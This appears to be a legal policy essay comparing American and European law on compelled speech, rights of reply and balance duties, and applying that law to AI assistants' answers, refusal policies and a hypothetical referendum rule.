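*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three standards American courts apply to laws that make a business say something. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech and requires a substantial interest and a rule no broader than necessary. The most lenient test covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures that do not unduly burden the company.

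Companies have found it easier to avoid the lenient test since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices in crisis pregnancy centres because abortion is controversial. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled subjects such as racism and misinformation. The judges suggested a state could still require companies to publish their existing moderation policies. The same court also blocked a law requiring online services to report risks to children, because companies would have to give opinions about what content is harmful.

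A duty to publish an assistant's refusal policy, with monthly counts of refusals, would mostly require companies to state facts. But if California copied the EU's duty to assess effects on "civic discourse", companies would have to decide what damages public debate. Requiring companies to give researchers data would avoid part of this problem, because the researchers would draw the conclusions. Even factual rules carry some legal risk, since the judge in *xAI v. Bonta* applied intermediate scrutiny to a duty to summarise training data.

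### Access to radio, newspapers and cable

On 27 November 1964 a Pennsylvania radio station broadcast an attack by the Reverend Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, who had written a book criticizing Senator Barry Goldwater. Hargis said that Cook had lost a newspaper job for making false charges and had then worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. Cook asked for free airtime to reply, and the station refused.

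The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, told the station to give him the time. Its **fairness doctrine** required broadcasters to cover public issues and present opposing views fairly. The US Supreme Court upheld the FCC's decision in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). There were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast, so the government could make licence holders share. The justices held that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters. They considered the risk that stations would respond by avoiding controversy speculative, but said they could reconsider if coverage shrank. The FCC abandoned the doctrine in 1987.

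The Court took the same worry much more seriously in a newspaper case, *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974). Pat Tornillo, who led a teachers' organisation, was running for the Florida legislature in 1972 when the *Miami Herald* published two hostile editorials about him. The paper refused to print his replies. A 1913 Florida law entitled candidates to a free reply with the same prominence as the original piece and up to the same length.

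Tornillo's side argued that newspaper chains and one-newspaper towns had put the power to shape opinion in a few hands. Chief Justice Warren Burger described this argument at length and did not deny that it might be valid, but the Court unanimously struck down the law. It reasoned that ordering a newspaper to print something restricts it just as forbidding it to print something does. Printing replies costs money and takes up space, and editors might stop criticising candidates to avoid having to do it. The Court added that the law would intrude on editors' choices even if a reply cost nothing and displaced no other material. The last reason matters most for AI, because an extra paragraph costs a developer almost nothing.

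The Court treated cable television differently. A 1992 law made cable systems with more than 12 channels reserve up to a third of them for local commercial stations. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), the Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the duty did not depend on what the stations or the cable company said. Viewers were also unlikely to think the cable company endorsed the stations' programmes. And unlike a newspaper, which cannot stop its readers from buying another one, the company owned the wire into the home and could silence a rival "with a mere flick of the switch".

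The justices still wanted proof that local stations were in danger, so they sent the case back. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1997), they upheld the law by five votes to four. Justice Stephen Breyer cast the fifth vote but would not rely on the argument that cable companies were competing unfairly.

### The right of reply in Europe

In 1974 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers recommended that people be able to reply to inaccurate facts about themselves in the media to correct them, and in 2004 it extended the recommendation to online media. The American Convention on Human Rights makes such a reply a right.

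Mustafa Eker, a newspaper publisher in the Turkish town of Sinop, wrote that the local journalists' association no longer served its purpose. Turkish courts ordered him to print the association's reply. *The right of reply under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Hempel, 2018) analyses the resulting judgment, *Eker v. Turkey* (2017). The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the order interfered with Eker's freedom of expression but found it proportionate, noting that he did not have to change his editorial and could publish his own version again. The court also held that replies protect reputation and contribute to a plurality of opinions.

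The Council of Europe's rules let a newspaper refuse a reply that does more than correct the disputed facts. A case note, *EHRC 2018/20* (2018), criticises the Court for accepting a reply that went further and cast doubt on a journalist's professional integrity.

The order in *Axel Springer SE v. Germany* (2023) was easier to defend. The newspaper *Die Welt* had linked K., an official of a left-wing party, to the disappearance of assets that had belonged to East Germany's ruling party. A Berlin court made it print her correction on the same page as the original article but rejected her demand for a front-page announcement. Berlin law limits such replies to facts. The Strasbourg judges found no violation.

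A severe penalty can still make a justified duty unlawful. In *Kaperzyński v. Poland* (2012), listed by the group Human Rights Action, a harsh sentence for refusing to publish a reply violated freedom of expression. In *Melnychuk v. Ukraine* (2005), the Court accepted a newspaper's refusal to print a reply that was obscene and abusive.

### Sources, corrections and refusals

A right of reply would work badly for an AI assistant because the reply might never reach the people who saw the original answer. It would be more useful to require developers to stop the system from repeating a false statement and to tell affected users where possible. Two justices in *Tornillo* said the ruling did not settle whether a state may require a retraction once someone has proved defamation. An American law limited to such cases would therefore have a better chance of being upheld than a general duty to correct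 political errors.

*Turner* would give some support to a duty to treat news sources fairly, if the duty protected all publishers regardless of their views. But no AI developer controls the only connection into a home, as the cable operators in *Turner* did, and a developer could cite *Moody* to defend its choice of sources. A rule requiring equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing sources would be harder to defend in either system, because a regulator would have to classify the sources' politics.

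A ban on discriminatory refusals could mean two different things. If an assistant refuses Spanish-speaking voters more often than English-speaking voters who ask the same question, a state can require equal service without choosing a message. But a law could also require an assistant that will write a pamphlet against Donald Trump to write one against the king of Thailand. In *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression*, Inserra (2026) compares a developer's design choices to a newspaper editorial board's decisions. He relies on *303 Creative* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a website designer to create messages she disagreed with.

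That comparison fits a deliberate policy better than a refusal nobody intended. Inserra, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, also cites *Chiles*, a 2026 case in which the Supreme Court ruled eight to one against Colorado's ban on conversion therapy as it applied to a counsellor. If a state cannot dictate a licensed professional's viewpoint, it will struggle to dictate a chatbot's, at least if the chatbot's answers count as speech.

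### One referendum law in two legal systems

Suppose a European country is about to hold a referendum on building nuclear power stations. For the six weeks before the vote, a new law requires any assistant asked about the referendum to state the main arguments of both official campaigns. The developer may choose the wording and add whatever it likes.

The law interferes with the developer's freedom of expression under Article 10, as the order to carry a television channel did in *Google v. Russia*. The government could reply that it is protecting voters' right to receive varied information. It could add that the law restricts the developer only slightly, since the assistant can attribute the arguments to the campaigns and then criticise both. Moldova's balance rules in *NIT* were much more restrictive, although they applied to television news bulletins at a time when channels were scarce.

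The law would probably survive a challenge at the European Court of Human Rights if an independent regulator enforced it with modest penalties, though poor drafting could still cause it to fail. Someone who asks only for the date of the vote does not need to hear the arguments about nuclear waste, and an assistant must be free to point out a campaign's false claim. The regulator would also have to judge whether each summary was fair. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot treated the two sides differently even though its instructions were equal.

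The government could avoid judging summaries by supplying the campaigns' own texts. The justices in *Red Lion* quoted John Stuart Mill's view that people should hear arguments from those who actually believe them. But the developer would then have to carry other people's words, a greater intrusion on its editorial choices.

If California passed the same law for its ballot measures, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny, because the law singles out one subject and specifies what an answer on it must include. California could argue that its law favours neither side and, unlike Florida's in *Tornillo*, does not penalise criticism, but the law would still intrude on editorial choice. *Red Lion* would not help the state, because that decision relied on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, which assistants do not need. *Turner* would help little, because this duty depends on content and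 users can open another assistant. The state could not rely on the lenient test for business disclosures either, because campaign arguments are not "uncontroversial", as that test requires.

California has a strong interest in informing voters, but it already publishes a guide with arguments for and against each ballot measure. A judge could easily point to the guide as a less restrictive way to inform them, so the law would probably fail in court.

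In both places, developers could also avoid the duty by refusing all questions about the vote, which would leave voters with less information. A legislature could forbid those refusals too, but that would force companies to discuss a subject they would rather avoid.

**A law that also bars the assistant from giving its own assessment** is much harder to defend in Europe. The developer could not give its own view at all, whereas the Turkish publisher could print his side again. Voters would also lose, because someone who asked whether a campaign's cost estimate was accurate would get two competing claims and no answer.

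Supporters of a ban could point out that Britain already stops broadcasters from giving their own opinions on current political controversies, and that AI models can be very persuasive. Those reasons might be enough for a narrow ban on telling people how to vote in the last few weeks before an election to survive a legal challenge, but probably not for a ban on any assessment, even of whether a factual claim is true.

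In the United States the extra clause would almost certainly fail. In 1940 the FCC imposed a similar rule on radio stations, requiring them to present other people's views fairly without voicing their own, but it later dropped the rule. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on editorials by public stations that received federal grants. Congress could not silence stations that used scarce frequencies and public money, so a state could hardly silence a private developer. Even if a court decided that the developer was not speaking, users could also object that the clause kept information from them.

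### Author or conduit?

The Munich court treated Google's AI summary as Google's own statement, which let the publishers sue Google over it. The same reasoning would help Google resist a balance rule, because a company that writes its own answers is more like the *Miami Herald* than a cable operator that only passes on other people's material.

Justice Byron White wrote in *Tornillo* that a newspaper can be free from government censorship and still be liable for what it prints. A problem arises when a government treats an assistant's answer as the company's own speech in a defamation case, then regulates the answer's balance as though the company were a neutral carrier. If the answer is the company's own speech, the government has to justify the balance rule as a limit on that speech.

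Developers have a similar problem. If the farmers' party sued over the invented pension plan, the developer might argue that no one at the company wrote the answer and that the model only produced likely words. If the developer later challenges a balance rule on the grounds that such answers are its editorial judgement, the government will cite that earlier argument against it.

That would weaken the company's claim but not necessarily defeat it. Congress protected online services in 1996 from liability for most of what their users post, and the Supreme Court still treated platforms' moderation as expressive in *Moody*. It is unsettled whether the 1996 protection covers text a model generates. A developer could also consistently claim its written policies as its own expression while disowning unexpected errors.

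Like Bassini, Lyons (2026) does not think speech needs a human author to be protected. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, he points out that the Supreme Court protected violent video games even though players' choices determine what happens in them. A developer could therefore deny writing an answer and still argue that the law protects it. But much of Lyons's case rests on the user's right to receive information, so it works much better against the referendum law's ban on assessments than against its duty to include both campaigns, which gives users more to read.

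### Helping public debate without controlling answers

In *Tornillo*, the Supreme Court quoted the legal scholar Thomas Emerson, who preferred encouraging more outlets over "compelling a few outlets to represent everybody". Governments can also encourage more AI assistants, though each way of doing so has drawbacks.

A **public-service assistant** could answer from official voting information and public broadcasters' reporting, and present both referendum campaigns, without placing any duty on private developers. The public would pay for staff and computing every year, even if few people used it. Its mistakes would also seem official. The greater danger is that ministers would influence its answers, as politicians influenced Moldova's national television channel, so it would need legal independence and secure funding. It would be cheaper for the electoral commission to publish the campaigns'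 arguments in a form that any assistant can easily retrieve.

**Support for journalism** would help maintain the reporting that assistants draw on. *Einfluss KI-basierter Suchzusammenfassungsfunktionen auf unser Informationsökosystem* (2026) describes proposals that the think tank interface sent to German politicians in April 2026. The think tank wants governments to start with competition law and existing digital law, and to consider more funding for independent journalism in the long term. Someone would have to decide which outlets qualify, and an editor who depends on a grant may hesitate to criticise the government that pays it. The funding also would not ensure that assistants cite the reporting or that people read it.

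The think tank also suggests requiring labels that show the quality of an AI answer's sources. These labels would be compelled speech, and American courts might well regard source quality as an opinion.

**Competition policy** limits developers' business choices without dictating their models' answers. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that freedom of the press does not exempt publishers from competition law. Authorities could therefore challenge a merger or an exclusive deal that kept rival assistants off people's phones. Such cases can take years, and more companies will not necessarily produce more varied answers, because generative AI can make expression more uniform even without a monopoly. The Council of Europe's drafters cite a study in which people using generative AI came up with better product ideas individually, but the ideas of the group as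 a whole were 41% less diverse.

Developers could also set up a voluntary complaints body. American journalism had one, the National News Council, founded in 1973 to examine claims of inaccurate reporting. It could not force news organisations to cooperate, and it closed in 1984.
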